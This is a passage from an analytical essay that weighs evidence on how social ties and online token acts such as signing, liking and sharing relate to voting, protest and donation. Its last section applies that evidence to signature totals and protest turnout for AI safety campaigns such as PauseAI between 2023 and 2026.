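The researchers also looked at the friends of people who received the message. Facebook had chosen the recipients at random, so if their friends behaved differently from the friends of people who got no message, similarity between friends could not explain the difference, as it might have with the equals signs. The average user had 149 Facebook friends. Bond and colleagues counted about ten of these as close, based on how often they and the user interacted on the site, and treated the other 139 as ordinary friends.

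Ordinary friends had the larger total effect on clicking the button, a token act, accounting for an estimated 886,000 extra clicks compared with 559,000 for close friends. Voting takes a trip to a polling station, and the researchers found no evidence that ordinary friends had any effect on it. Each close friend who received the message raised a user's likelihood of voting by 0.224 percentage points. This came to about 282,000 extra votes, compared with only about 60,000 from the message's direct effect on the people who received it. The importance of close friends for voting is much as Gladwell would have expected, but here their influence spread through Facebook.

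Bond and colleagues showed that a close friend has far more influence on voting than an ordinary one, but whether many ordinary friends together have some influence remains open. Across 139 ordinary friends, an effect of 0.003 percentage points per friend would add up to slightly more than the direct effect of the message. The experiment could not have detected an effect that small. Even for clicks, with about ten times as many users in the sample, chance alone could produce differences of about 0.01 points per friend.

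Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when one more appeal to vote should have less effect because people already hear so many. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched about 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people who got the full treatment and 73.91% among those who got none, a gap that could have been chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, which was unlikely to be chance. Each close friend who saw the banner added about 0.10 points. The total came to roughly 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them from close friends of the recipients. The researchers reported no figures for ordinary friends this time, so the results support the influence of strong ties but add no evidence about weak ones.

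One result from 2012 is discouraging for campaigns that rely on posts. Some users saw stories among their friends' updates saying that a particular friend had voted. These stories had no detectable effect on the close friends of the people who saw them. The banner at the top of the page did affect viewers' close friends, but it also had a button and a link to polling places, so its position may not be the only reason.

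All these effects are small for each person. Scientific American, citing James Fowler, one of the researchers, reported at the time that door-knocking can raise turnout by about 8% and emails by 1% or less. Fowler also warned that other kinds of behaviour might not respond the same way. Voting is legal, respectable and over in an hour, and most of the people in the 2012 sample would have voted anyway. Joining a march is more demanding, and hardly anyone does it regularly.

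### Marches in Paris and Russia

In January 2015, after gunmen killed 12 people at the offices of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, more than a million people gathered for a march in Paris. *Social networks and protest participation* (Larson, Nagler and colleagues, 2019) used location tags to find 764 people who had tweeted about the attack from the site of the march, and compared them with 764 who had used the same hashtags elsewhere in Paris that day. As with Freedom Summer, both groups had already expressed support, and the question was who also turned up in person.

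The people at the march had many more connections with one another than the people elsewhere did. CSMaP's *You’re More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too* (2020), a summary from the New York University centre where two of the researchers worked, reports that 40% of the marchers had no Twitter tie to anyone else in their group, compared with over 80% of the people elsewhere. The marchers also had more mutual ties, where two people follow each other, and more triangles, where two of a person's contacts are also connected to each other. Such ties would be expected if marching were a complex contagion.

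A tie here means that one person follows another, which may not count as a tie by Granovetter's standard, though mutual follows are better evidence of one. The 60% figure is also suspiciously high. If a typical marcher had 100 friends in a crowd of a million, the chance that any of them was among 764 particular people would be about 7%. So the people who tweeted their location from the march were probably a close-knit set for some other reason. They may have included journalists, for example, who follow each other and would have been there whatever their friends did. The study shows that supporters who marched were better connected than supporters who didn't, and that this difference is visible online. It doesn't establish that having friends at a protest makes people go, although the headline of the summary suggests it does.

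The strongest evidence that a platform can bring people out to protest comes from Russia, where fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011 set off protests across the country. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) covers 625 cities, 133 of which had at least one protest on the first weekend. It examines whether wider use of VK, the main Russian social network, caused more protest. Simply comparing cities could not answer this, because a city with many VK users probably has more young and educated people, who might protest anyway.

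Enikolopov and colleagues got around this by using the site's history. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and his first users were mostly students there. Their friends and relatives back home joined next, so cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years got an early start, and they still had more VK users in 2011. Whether a city sent more students in those years than slightly earlier or later should have nothing to do with its politics, so the researchers used only the part of VK's popularity that came from this chance difference.

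*Social Media and Protest Participation* estimates that 10% more VK users in a city made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. If this result only reflected some cities being more prone to protest, VK use in 2011 should also have predicted where people protested before the site existed. It did not, whether at the end of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997–2002 or in 2005. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the method relies on an accident that affected VK use, and it can go wrong when the accident explains only a little of the variation in that use. The references in the 2023 *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* concern this problem.

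VK seems to have increased protest by helping people who were already angry to act together, rather than by giving them news that state television would not report. Cities with more VK users gave the government more votes, and in a survey weeks before the election, their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest. VK's effect was greater in big cities, where coordinating is harder. In those cities, there was also less protest when users were split between VK and Facebook. People discussed the fraud on both sites, so the split would not have kept the news from them, but it would have made it harder for friends to plan together.

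In Russia, the platform provided little information critical of the government but increased turnout quite a lot, the opposite of what Gladwell would have expected. The study doesn't show what kind of ties people used, because it compared cities and couldn't track who went with whom. But VK grew in these cities because students brought in their friends and relatives, so strong ties are a plausible part of the explanation.

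### Getting people to come back

Turnout at one event is weak evidence of whether a movement will last. Some twenty years after Freedom Summer, McAdam traced both the applicants who had gone and the no-shows. Those who had gone were much more active on the left. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, an essay on his book, reports that he found taking part in Freedom Summer to be by far the strongest predictor of later activism. Contact with other volunteers in 1970 also predicted it. The volunteers who were still active when he found them were those who had kept up their organisations and their ties to other activists.

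But those who went already differed from those who didn't in their friends and experience, so some of the later gap would probably have appeared even if the summer had never happened. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to attend a protest could separate the effect of going from these earlier differences.

In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and colleagues paid randomly selected students in Hong Kong to help estimate the size of the crowd at the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2017, which required them to attend. They also varied how many students got the offer in each group of classmates in the same year and subject. The march was annual, so the researchers could see who came back in 2018, when they offered no payment.

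Students who had received the offer were more likely to return, but only if enough of their classmates had received it too. If that holds elsewhere, an organiser with forty places on a coach would do better to give them to a few groups of people who already see each other every week than to forty people from different towns, who would be less likely to come back the following year.

The strongest objection to relying on this evidence is that it covers students of one university at one annual march, and classmates are only a rough stand-in for friends. Paying people to attend also brings in some who would never have gone for the cause and who may depend unusually heavily on company, though most people at their first protest are not very committed either.

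In a related experiment, Cantoni and colleagues asked Hong Kong students before the July march of 2016 whether they planned to go and how many others they expected (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). The day before the march, they told a random selection the true share of fellow students in the survey who planned to take part. Students who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer were going became more likely. This complicates the idea that crowds attract crowds, since the students seem to have been willing to leave the march to others if enough were going.

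Complex contagion predicts the reverse, but both can be true because the students in the experiment learned about a crowd of fellow students who were mostly strangers. Hearing that thousands will attend makes one's own presence less necessary, while hearing that three friends will attend makes going more enjoyable and harder to get out of. A campaign that advertises a huge turnout may therefore give its supporters a reason to stay at home, and it would do better to tell them which of their friends are coming.

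But the July march was an established event that would clearly go ahead. With a new protest, people may worry that few others will come, and the promise of a large crowd could persuade them to go. A large crowd also offers protection where the police are violent. Enikolopov and colleagues, who mention the Hong Kong result, add that help with practical arrangements raises turnout whether or not people are inclined to leave protesting to others.

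### What slow organising builds

Gladwell also assumed that networks without a centre can't work out a strategy. Tufekci, one of his first critics, reached a similar view by another route in her 2017 book *Twitter and Tear Gas*. She accepted that online networks could fill a square with protesters, but worried that they could do it too easily.

The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food, toilets and a sound system for about 250,000 people. Tufekci argues that this tedious work was valuable in itself, because people who solve many practical problems together learn to make decisions, settle quarrels and trust each other. She calls these gains "network internalities". Fifty years later, the Gezi Park protesters used phones and social media to gather a huge crowd within days, and ran a camp with a library and free food. But when the government offered to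 talk, they had no agreed way to choose representatives or decide what to accept. Such movements usually then enter what Tufekci calls a "tactical freeze", in which they keep repeating the tactic that first brought people together because they have no means of agreeing on another.

Crowds from different periods are therefore not comparable. In 1963 a politician who saw a quarter of a million people on the Mall could infer that somebody was able to organise that many people and might do it again at the next election. Today a crowd that size may have formed in a week, so a politician can infer much less from it.

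Hong Kong in 2019 is the hardest case for this argument. Protesters there had no central leadership, planned through messaging apps and an online forum, and changed their tactics constantly for months. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had set off the protests, though it conceded little else. Tufekci's defenders could reply that the city had years of practice, including the annual marches, and that established groups called the largest demonstrations. That seems right to me, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any movement that adapts well will have some earlier experience. It is also not clear why saving time on logistics should prevent a movement from building capacity in some other way. A group that fills a square in three days could spend the next three months holding meetings. Tufekci's cases suggest that such groups often don't do this, but they don't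 show that it's impossible.

For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, to find out why some chapters had many more active members than others. To explain the difference, she distinguished mobilising from organising. Mobilising means getting as many people as possible to take part, usually by making it easy. A mobiliser might email a link to ten thousand people and consider five hundred clicks a success. Organising means turning some of those people into leaders. An organiser might ask one of the five hundred to run the next meeting with two others, talk with her afterwards about how it went, and then ask her to find someone to run the one after that.

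The most active chapters used both easy requests to find people and harder ones to develop them. The harder requests made volunteers depend on each other, which created strong ties where there had been none. This fits with Freedom Summer, where volunteers went partly because of their friends and remained activists partly because of the friendships they kept up. A campaign that starts with few strong ties can therefore build more, but it will need people with the time to do so.

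Han's evidence comes from comparing a small number of chapters, and some chapters may hand out responsibility because they already have capable and dedicated members. A chapter with three exhausted members has nobody to hand it to. Organising is also slow. If a vote in parliament is two weeks off, five thousand phone calls from people who will never call again may be more useful than thirty new leaders.

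### How much of Gladwell's claim about ties survives

The part about other participants holds up fairly well. In every study here that compared people who acted with similar people who didn't, those who acted had more or closer ties to others who were acting. The Facebook and Hong Kong experiments make it hard to attribute all of this to like-minded people finding each other. If anything, Gladwell's claim was too narrow, since he had dangerous activism in mind and close friends also influence whether people vote. But such friends aren't necessary. Many people vote or march without prompting from them, and ties can also keep people at home.

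People use social media to talk to their sisters and best friends as well as to acquaintances, so Gladwell was wrong to treat the platforms as made up of weak ties. In *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013) asked Facebook users to name their closest friends in real life, and could identify those friends from how often the pair interacted on the site. In the 2010 voting experiment, close friendships made up 7% of all friendships on Facebook but accounted for all the influence on voting that the researchers could detect. Bond and colleagues concluded that online mobilisation works mainly through friendships that probably exist offline as well.

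A supporter's click on "join" is a poor substitute for knowing about those friendships. Huang, Wang and Yuan (2013), in *De-Virtualizing Social Events*, interviewed 31 people in Taiwan about event invitations, mostly on Facebook. They had skipped 17 of the 43 events they had accepted. The true no-show rate is probably lower, because the researchers had asked for events that people agreed to attend and then missed. But 12 of the 31 said that pressing the button didn't mean they had promised to come.

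## What signing or sharing does to later action

Someone who clicks "join" and then stays at home might have stayed at home anyway. Critics who say that clicking replaces something better are making a causal claim, so they need evidence that the same person would have done more if nobody had asked them to click.

Schumann and Klein (2015) named two ways a token act might affect later action. As a "substitute", it satisfies people, so they sign a petition, feel they have done their part and skip a march they would otherwise have joined. As a "stepping stone", it draws them in, perhaps because they start to think of themselves as supporters. A signature may also have neither effect and only show that the signer cares at least a little, in which case keen people sign and march while lukewarm people only sign. Byrka, Sciara and colleagues (2026), in *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead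 to Impactful Action?*, describe a version of this idea from environmental psychology, in which posting about the climate and cycling to work express the same attitude. On this view, people with a weak attitude stop at the post because it takes less effort.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. A campaign could ask a random half of its mailing list to sign a petition, then invite the whole list to a march a week later. Fewer people will come from the petition half if signing is a substitute for marching, and more will come if it is a stepping stone. If signing only reveals commitment, equal numbers will come from each half, but within the petition half, signers will still be more likely to come than non-signers. Comparing signers with non-signers therefore can't distinguish a stepping stone from a sign of commitment. The campaign would have to compare everyone it asked to sign,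 whether or not they did, with everyone it didn't ask. It would also have to record who came, since people often say they will come and then don't. Equal turnout could still hide opposite effects if signing makes some people less involved and others more involved.

### A million members and 2,600 donors

The best-known figures on low conversion come from Save Darfur, an American campaign about the atrocities in western Sudan. The campaign had a page on Causes, an application that let Facebook users join a cause, invite friends and donate. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses the page's records for its first 989 days, from May 2007 to January 2010. By the end of that period, the page had 1,174,612 members, who had donated a total of $90,776.

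The researchers calculated conversion rates for the 1,085,463 members who had at least 300 days to act after joining. Of these, 99.76% never donated through the page and 72.19% never recruited anyone. About 2,600 members donated, nearly 95% of them only once. About 300,000 recruited someone, but inviting a friend takes a few clicks and is close to a token act itself.

The most influential 1% of members, together with everyone who joined through them directly or indirectly, accounted for 63% of the page's members and 47% of the money it raised. The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for members who had found the page on their own as for those recruited by a friend. We would expect this if joining mostly revealed commitment, since people who go looking for a cause probably cared about it already. Among recruited members, the odds of donating were about seven times as high if the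 recruiter had also donated. The recruiters may have influenced them, but friends also tend to have similar incomes and views, and the researchers lacked the information about members needed to separate the two explanations.

Whether 0.24% is low depends on the comparison. Lewis and colleagues noted that typically 2% to 8% of people who receive an appeal by post give $10 to $50, and that Save Darfur raised over $1 million by post in the 2008 financial year. The average gift on Facebook was similar, at $29.06, but far fewer people gave. However, charities send these letters to ask for money, whereas joining a page only requires agreement. Some of the gap may also be due to Causes itself. In the discussion on the journal's page for the study, Dave Karpf pointed out that the company made money by finding potential supporters whom organisations could contact later, so it had built the site to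 reach many people. Bridgit Evans, who had worked in the Save Darfur movement, said campaigners knew that people didn't trust Facebook with their donations.

The study also has no record of what members did elsewhere. In the same discussion, Tufekci wondered how many teenagers had given nothing but become politically active after learning about the issue there. She also doubted that more donations would have saved Darfur, and thought many members might have felt the same. Lewis answered that people unwilling to recruit one friend or give one dollar were unlikely to be contributing much in other ways. That is surely right about most of the million members, but less convincing about the small minority who matter for the conversion rate. A member who sent a cheque by post is counted as someone who never gave, and just 2,600 such people would double the rate.

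Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". Their data show that a million members can produce very little money, but not that joining made anyone less generous, because there was no comparison group of similar people who were never offered the page. They suggested, but did not test, that members could see how large the page was and left the giving to others, much as the Hong Kong students left the marching to others. If they are right, the size of the group discouraged giving, whatever effect joining itself had.

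A Facebook campaign for the charity Heifer International reached 6.4 million users and produced 30 donations. *From slacktivism to activism* (Chou, Hsu and Hernon, 2020) describes those users as people who had liked or shared the campaign, but most of them may never have clicked on anything, so the figures don't give a conversion rate from liking to giving.

### Public and private support

The experiment that critics of slacktivism cite most often, by Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), tested whether it matters who can see the token act. Brayden King, another participant in the discussion of the Darfur study, summarised one part of it. People who joined a Facebook group where their friends could see it were less likely to agree to stuff envelopes for the campaign than people who joined privately. The difference disappeared when the researchers encouraged participants to think about how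 the cause matched their values. In another part, the researchers gave people a pin, either to wear on their coat or in a small envelope, and then asked for a donation. They reasoned that part of the motive for helping is to look good, which wearing the pin satisfies but taking one home in an envelope does not, so private supporters still want to act in line with their values.

This clever design compares two kinds of token act with each other. To find out whether a token act reduces later help, we also need a comparison group of people who were never asked for one. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, point out that in two of the original studies, people who had shown support did not differ significantly from people who had not been asked to. The gap between public and private support may therefore exist because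 private support encourages later help, without public support reducing it.

No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments. In the closest later experiment that Moussaoui and colleagues describe, participants shared a video about a social cause on Facebook, either publicly or anonymously. Those who shared it publicly became more willing to volunteer, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The wish to make a good impression did not explain the result.

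Moussaoui and colleagues then tried to vary the motive in three experiments on blood donation, with 483 people in total. Participants first imagined themselves in one of two stories they were given to read. One was about helping an old person, to put them in a helpful frame of mind, and the other was about impressing an interviewer, to make them think about appearances. A randomly chosen half then did something small to support blood donation, and the researchers compared them with the other half.

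In the first experiment, with 184 people on a Swiss campus, the small act was accepting a badge. Among those who had read the helping story, people who took the badge had about four times the odds of volunteering a few hours for a publicity campaign. After the interview story, the badge made no detectable difference. A week later, 68% of the people who had accepted a badge said they hadn't worn it. The second experiment had 145 online participants, some of whom wrote a slogan. It found no effect on participants' intention to give blood.

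The third experiment took place two weeks before a real blood drive on campus, and 154 people later reported whether they had gone to donate. Among those who had read the interview story, writing a slogan cut the odds of donating by an estimated 90%, with a plausible range of 7% to 99%. The helping story, which had raised volunteering in the first experiment, made no difference in this one.

Moussaoui and colleagues pooled the three experiments and estimated that a token act raised later support by 0.31 standard deviations after the helping story and lowered it by 0.26 after the interview story. Chance alone could explain either figure, and they called the results undetermined. The stories also may not have changed people's motives much. In the second experiment, people who had read about the interview were no more concerned with making a good impression than those who had read about helping.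 The idea that motives decide the outcome is sensible, but these experiments support it only weakly.

### The feeling of having done enough

People may also stop because they think they have already contributed, whether or not anyone saw them do it. Schumann and Klein's experiments are the clearest evidence for this. In one, which Moussaoui and colleagues describe, some participants saw a group's website and then went straight to a questionnaire, while others first had to post a comment on the site. Those who posted were less willing to join an offline action. Schumann and Klein attributed this to people's sense that they had already made a satisfactory contribution to the group. Unlike the Darfur study, this experiment had a comparison group. However, it measured willingness in a laboratory shortly afterwards, rather than actual participation. Writing a required comment is also a little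 different from choosing to sign something.

*All click, no action?* invited 143 participants, most of them students, to look at the website of a fictional campaign against domestic violence towards migrant women. They could choose whether to share an article from it on their own social media accounts, and 36 did. A message then told a random half of all participants that such sharing had a large impact and the rest that it had a small one. It also offered everyone the chance to sign a petition, register for a demonstration or sign up to write to their member of parliament. The people who had shared the article had 59% lower odds of doing any of these things than those who had not.

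The researchers presented this as a replication of Schumann and Klein, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect because people chose for themselves whether to share. The usual worry is that keen people share more, which would have made the sharers look more active, so a negative result is fairly surprising. A simple explanation, unrelated to feeling satisfied, is that some people dislike posting about politics where their friends will see it and may have preferred to sign the petition. Since signing counted as further action, the result may partly reflect people choosing one token act over another. It is weak evidence on whether sharing keeps anyone from attending a demonstration.

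A week later, the researchers asked everyone which of 33 kinds of political action they had taken since, for any cause. Among people who were already fairly active online and had heard that sharing had a large impact, those who had shared the article reported about 17% of the listed actions, compared with 6% for those who hadn't. Sharers who had heard that sharing made little difference, or who had little previous activity, showed no such gain. The researchers' explanation was that experienced activists who believed their contribution had mattered felt more able to make a difference, and participants' answers partly supported this.

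The result is attractive to organisers, who can easily tell people that their signature helped. But only 17 people had both shared the article and received the encouraging message, so the result for the most active of them depends on a handful of students. Another experiment, discussed by Byrka and colleagues, points the other way. People who wanted to be "green" got positive, negative or no feedback on the green products they had bought. Those who got positive feedback recycled less afterwards than those who got negative feedback, and those who got none fell in between. According to the theory behind this, people who aspire to be a certain kind of person work hardest when they feel they are falling short. The two findings may be compatible, since hearing that their signature helped can show people that effort works without suggesting that they are already good environmentalists.

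Substitution is a form of what psychologists call moral licensing, the tendency to behave a little worse after doing something good. Moral licensing is not well established, so it doesn't give substitution a firm basis. Moussaoui and colleagues report that three large studies tried to reproduce it, and that the combined data from these and the original studies showed no significant effect. Byrka and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis in which people did behave worse after a good deed, though mostly when others had observed it. That finding fits Kristofferson's account of public support but is harder to reconcile with the experiment on sharing videos.

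The argument that small actions lead to larger ones has similar problems. It rests largely on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Decades of experiments suggest that the effect is real, but many attempts to reproduce it have failed and some have found the reverse. It seems to work best when the larger request is for the same cause. In an experiment by Lee and Hsieh (2013), for example, people who had signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity. But participants chose whether to sign, so the difference may again reflect how much they already cared about the issue.

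The largest body of pooled evidence concerns environmental behaviour, where researchers have long hoped that small green habits would lead to bigger ones. In a meta-analysis that Byrka and colleagues cite, doing one green thing raised people's intention to do another by 0.17 standard deviations, a small effect, but changed what they actually did by −0.03, practically nothing. A second meta-analysis, using different statistical methods, also found strong evidence of no overall effect. Most of these behaviours are private and domestic, so we should be careful about applying the result to protest. Still, it is what we would expect if easy acts mostly revealed attitudes people already had. The gap between intention and behaviour also suggests that studies that only ask what people intend to do may be misleading.

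### The form of the pledge

Chou and colleagues looked for ways to make online pledges work better. They started with 93 students, who all pledged to support behavioural research by clicking "Like", typing their initials or drawing a signature with the cursor. The researchers then asked the students to suggest ways to recruit participants for studies. More than half offered none. Those who had drawn a signature gave 1.82 suggestions on average, compared with 0.96 for those who had typed their initials and 0.77 for those who had clicked "Like".

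Chou and colleagues then ran a field trial at a university volunteering centre. At the start of term, volunteers were randomly assigned one of three ways to pledge that they would turn up reliably. Some clicked "Like" and some typed their initials. The rest thought of somebody who had helped make them who they were, and typed that person's initials next to their own. According to the centre's time logs, the 132 volunteers who stayed until the end of the three months worked an average of 7.29 hours in total after a "Like", 8.12 after typing their own initials and 9.09 after adding another person's.

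This result is useful partly because the trial measured real work over months, which hardly any other study in this literature does. It also suggests that a person can feel accountable to someone close who knows nothing about the pledge. A campaign could copy the idea for free. But everyone in the trial had already signed up to volunteer and everyone made a pledge, so the trial can't show whether clicking "Like" increased people's hours, reduced them or left them unchanged. The differences were also barely statistically significant, and there seems to be no replication of this trial either.

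### Why active people are active everywhere

Survey results seem much more positive than experimental ones. Boulianne's meta-analysis, *Twenty Years of Digital Media Effects on Civic and Political Participation*, combined results from more than 300,000 respondents in 50 countries, covering 1995 to 2016. People who used digital media more also took more part in offline activities such as voting, volunteering and protesting, and the relationship grew stronger over time. *How Social Media Algorithms Shape Offline Civic Participation* (Jung, Dai and Albarracín, 2023) reviewed four such meta-analyses, including Boulianne's, and all had positive results. The average correlation with offline participation was 0.33 in a meta-analysis of 22 studies of social media and 0.14 in Boulianne's, which included 243 studies by that review's count. A meta-analysis of 63 studies of internet use found an average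 correlation of 0.18 with offline political participation.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.14 therefore accounts for about 2% of the differences between people in offline participation, and one of 0.33 for about 11%. These figures are modest, and they are only indirectly about signing and sharing because they cover digital media use in general, including reading the news and chatting with friends.

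*It's more than just a click* (2015) surveyed Greenpeace supporters about their online and offline activity. The more committed supporters performed more low-effort online actions for the organisation, and people who performed more of these actions were also more inclined to take part offline. The article took this as evidence against the word "slacktivism". The survey is good evidence against the stereotype that people who click are lazy and never do anything else, but it doesn't show that clicking does no harm.

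These surveys compare different people, while substitution is about what the same person would have done otherwise, so the survey findings can be right even if substitution occurs. In an invented example, 1,000 people have heard of a campaign. Of these, 200 are keen and each have a 30% chance of going to its march, while 800 are lukewarm and each have a 5% chance. Without a petition, we would expect 100 marchers, 60 of them keen and 40 lukewarm.

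Now the campaign launches a petition, and signing it lowers a person's chance of marching by a fifth, to 24% for keen people and 4% for lukewarm ones. Keen people are much more likely to sign, so 150 of them do, along with 100 of the lukewarm. Forty of the 250 signers march, as do 50 of the 750 non-signers. Researchers who surveyed both groups would find that 16% of signers marched, compared with under 7% of non-signers, and might well conclude that petitions lead to marches, even though this one reduced turnout by ten people.

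The same survey figures could come from a petition that changed nobody's behaviour or from one that encouraged people slightly. Comparing people who report equal interest in politics would help, but only as far as the questions measure that interest accurately. Following the same people over several years would show which act came first, but not whether it led to the other, because someone whose concern is growing will usually do the easy thing before the hard one anyway.

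Some findings in the meta-analyses suggest that interest in politics explains part of the correlation. Among young adults, political uses of digital media had a correlation of 0.20 with offline participation, against 0.06 for other uses. Boulianne attributes the correlation's growth over time to the spread of the technology, the rise of social networks and new tools such as petition sites. The internet may have become better at mobilising people, but as more political life moved online, what people did there would also have become a better guide to how political they already were. Jung and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about social media, say that most of the evidence is correlational and can't establish causes. They also reasonably object that the experiments mostly take place in laboratories and measure what people do in the next few minutes. Such experiments would not detect an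 effect that small acts have on people's habits or friendships over several years.

### How much clicking could be to blame

The low rate of conversion from clicks to later action is well documented. Apart from the Darfur figures, 59% of the 301 people whom Chou and colleagues surveyed online said they had probably or definitely pledged support on social media in the previous six months without following it up. The evidence that clicking causes this inaction is much weaker, and any such effect depends on who is watching, how active people were before and what they are asked to do next. The experiments are mostly small, several measure only intentions, and the results often reverse direction from one study to the next. The evidence that clicking leads people to do more is no better. As a best guess, the average effect on later action is close to zero.

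Even a large substitution effect would leave most of the low conversion rate unexplained. Suppose that joining the Save Darfur page reduced the odds of donating by 59%, the figure from *All click, no action?*, although that study did not measure donations and its sharers had selected themselves. Then about 0.6% of members would have donated if they had never joined, instead of 0.24%. That would have meant several thousand more donors, but the rate would still be well below the 2% that a poor postal appeal brings in. Joining would have to cut the odds by nearly nine tenths to explain the whole gap. Only the blood drive experiment produced an estimate that large, in one subgroup and with a very wide margin of error. It is more likely that nearly all of the million members would have given nothing either way.

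## AI safety campaigns from signatures to street protests

Lewis and colleagues could track whether the million Facebook users who joined the Save Darfur page went on to donate. AI safety campaigns have published no comparable data. They have signature totals and crowd estimates, but nobody seems to have checked which petition signers also joined a protest. The figures can still show the size and growth of each kind of support, and accounts by people who marched give some idea of why they came.

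### What the signature totals count

The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The early count was unreliable because anyone could type in a name. The list briefly included Xi Jinping and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed, and the institute stopped displaying new names until its staff had checked them. The institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025 with several hundred well-known signatories and passed 100,000 names before the end of that year.

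A six-month pause and a ban are different demands, so these totals don't show that support for either one tripled. People anywhere in the world could sign, so the totals also don't show how many supporters live near a particular march.

By September 2026, press reports put the number of signatures on petitions about AI in the "millions". The total is hard to interpret without knowing which petitions it includes. Anyone who signs three petitions counts three times, and the total may include both people who want labels on AI images and people who want the laboratories shut.

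*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days that same month, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Joseph Miller, who runs the branch, said it had grown fairly steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". A simple contagion should produce this kind of burst. Joining a campaign's list is still a token act, though it is slightly more than a signature because the campaign can then ask for something else.

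An employee who signs an open letter against their own company may be risking their career, so such letters don't belong in these signature totals.

Signature totals hardly ever fall. Someone who signed in 2023 and has since lost interest still counts, whereas each protest's turnout includes only the people who come that day. The gap between signatures and marchers would therefore widen every year even if people's behaviour never changed.

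### Turnout since 2023

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people to a Microsoft office in Brussels. Only two people attended the first in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office that year. "The first ever protest was organised by Alistair. I showed up," Miller told Foot. By October 2023 the campaign was planning simultaneous protests in seven places across six countries, which *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised as a record. Growth was slow after that. A London protest in June 2025 attracted only a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

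On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the offices of AI companies around King's Cross in London. Estimates of the crowd depended heavily on when and what people counted. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a Spectator column, Evans (2026) counted 100 people at what appears to have been the opening rally. Other press estimates ranged from a couple of hundred to Transformer's 300 at the peak. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300". Pull the Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march. These figures could all be true, since some people arrive late and others come only for the meeting. The exception is Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), in which a volunteer recalled marching with "thousands". PauseAI's count was close to the reporters', so organisers' figures aren't always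 inflated.

Protests for a pause should be considered separately from protests against AI in general, because people who would join one may avoid the other. Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco in March and July 2026 with a single demand, a conditional pause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* and a speaker's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, describe the March event. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) is a photo report on the July march, and *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) is a participant's blog post about it. Sloan wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about the "diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'".

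Torrez's report for the television station KTVU, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), covered an autumn rally on the last morning of a large software conference. A month later the nonprofit Irreplaceable, founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, called a national walkout. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and campuses, with placards such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Further actions followed in several cities on 14 November.

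PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street in London on 21 November. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives a much lower turnout figure than Mills (2026) does in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug led a broader march in London, which Murden (2026) covered for Socialist Worker in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. PauseAI's Swedish branch demonstrated in Stockholm the same day. Hådén (2026) had announced the demonstration in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten*, and Johansson (2026) reported on it in *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus*.

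| Date in 2026 | Place | Aim | Press count | Organiser's or participant's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | Pause, plus wider grievances | A couple of hundred to about 300 (Transformer) | Over 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
| March | San Francisco | Pause | A few dozen to a couple of hundred (Transformer) | About 150 (a speaker) |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Pause | Hundreds (Hunter) | Low hundreds (Sloan) |
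| 17 September | San Francisco | Pause | About two dozen (KTVU) | |
| 20 October | San Francisco, as part of the national walkout | Wider | About two dozen (KQED) | |
| 21 November | London | Pause | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) | About 1,000 (in Mills, probably from PauseAI) |
| 5 December | London | Wider | Hundreds (Murden) | |
| 5 December | Stockholm | Pause | Up to 800 (Johansson) | |

The figure of 1,000 for 21 November is the least reliable. Mills reports it alongside PauseAI's description of the march as its largest yet, which suggests the organisers supplied it. A count of "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to 900. Stockholm's crowd is arguably the most impressive in the series, because the city has about a ninth of London's population.

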